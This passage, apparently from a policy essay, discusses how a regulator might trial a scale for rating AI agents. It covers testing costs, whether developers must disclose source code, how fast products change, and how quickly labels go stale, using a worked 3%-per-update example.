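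A regulator could reduce the cost by testing written cases first, because they are cheap and would reveal the worst problems. Cihon and colleagues found that most developers who used the AutoGen framework kept its default settings, so assessors could study a popular framework once and then check each application for departures from it. Cihon and colleagues also suggest using AI to help grade code at scale, although a regulator would have to test the AI's ratings against those of independent people.

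Developers may refuse to hand over their source code, which could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. The trial can test whether assessors need it. If assessors who use only documents and a live test give the same ratings as assessors who read the code, a regulator has little reason to demand the code from everyone. If the ratings differ, the regulator has evidence for requiring disclosure, and assessors could inspect the code on the developer's premises under a duty of confidentiality. The comparison could begin with open-source agents, but proprietary products may have different problems, so the regulator would eventually need some companies to take part.

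The hardest objection to answer is that AI products change faster than a regulator can run a trial. Many of the tested versions would be obsolete by the time the regulator published the results, but this matters less because the trial evaluates the scale rather than the products. A scale that worked on 246 varied agents would probably work on their next versions if those had the same kinds of controls. It might fail on agents with new kinds of controls, so the regulator should repeat a smaller trial on new products every year and could also write cases about features that developers have announced but not yet released.

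Repeating the assessment after updates would also help the regulator decide how long a label should last. Suppose 3% of agents cross the legal threshold at each monthly update. After six months, about 17% would have crossed it at least once (1 − 0.97⁶). A label that lasted a year would then be too unreliable for a ban, even if every label had been correct when issued.
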